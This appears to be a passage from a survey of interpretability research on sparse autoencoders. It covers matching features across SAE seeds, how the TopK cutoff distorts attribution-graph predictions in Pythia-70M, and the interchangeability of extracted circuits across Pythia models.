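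Atoms with matching directions can still have different scores, because a score also depends on the weight. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision network and separately removed its closest match in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from another training run. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the second SAE had random directions.

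Li also gives a formula for how much two features differ at the layer itself, as a fraction of the first feature's squared size:

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho$$

In this formula, $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their weights across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of the sizes of those weights. If $\rho$ is 0.8, two features with identical directions and equally large weights still differ by 0.4, which is above the passing limit of 0.25. In the first test, this difference wrongly predicted whether a pair would pass for at most 1.3% of pairs, so a user can screen matches with little computation before comparing their relevance.

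### Features just below the cutoff

With a TopK SAE, a feature just below the cutoff has a weight of zero and therefore no relevance, even though a small change in the input could activate it. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature from a layer's SAE changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left that selection accounted for most of the change in the weights.

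Attribution graphs use gradients to estimate how features affect one another, and usually keep the original selection of features. In one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, their median error in predicting the new weights was 74% of the size of the true change. Reapplying the TopK rule after the predicted change reduced this to 12%. But when Li put the predicted weights back into the model, reapplying the rule made predictions of the change in verb preference less accurate. The average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 with the original selection. Predicting no change gave 0.237.

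The reconstruction error explains this reversal. When features enter and leave, their combined effect is larger than the model's own change in activation, and a change in the error cancels the excess. The test held the error constant, so the excess remained. A fixed error node is appropriate for dividing the score of one input, but it can give misleading results when features are changed.

The cutoff also makes graphs from different seeds look less alike than they are. Li rewrote the features of one SAE as combinations of another's and reconstructed 85% of a graph, measured by its squared size. This share fell to 47% when the second graph included only its selected features. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered about three quarters of that drop.

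Different graphs can represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a sequence-copying task from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but worked almost equally well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The units were attention heads and MLPs, so whether SAE feature circuits are equally interchangeable remains untested.
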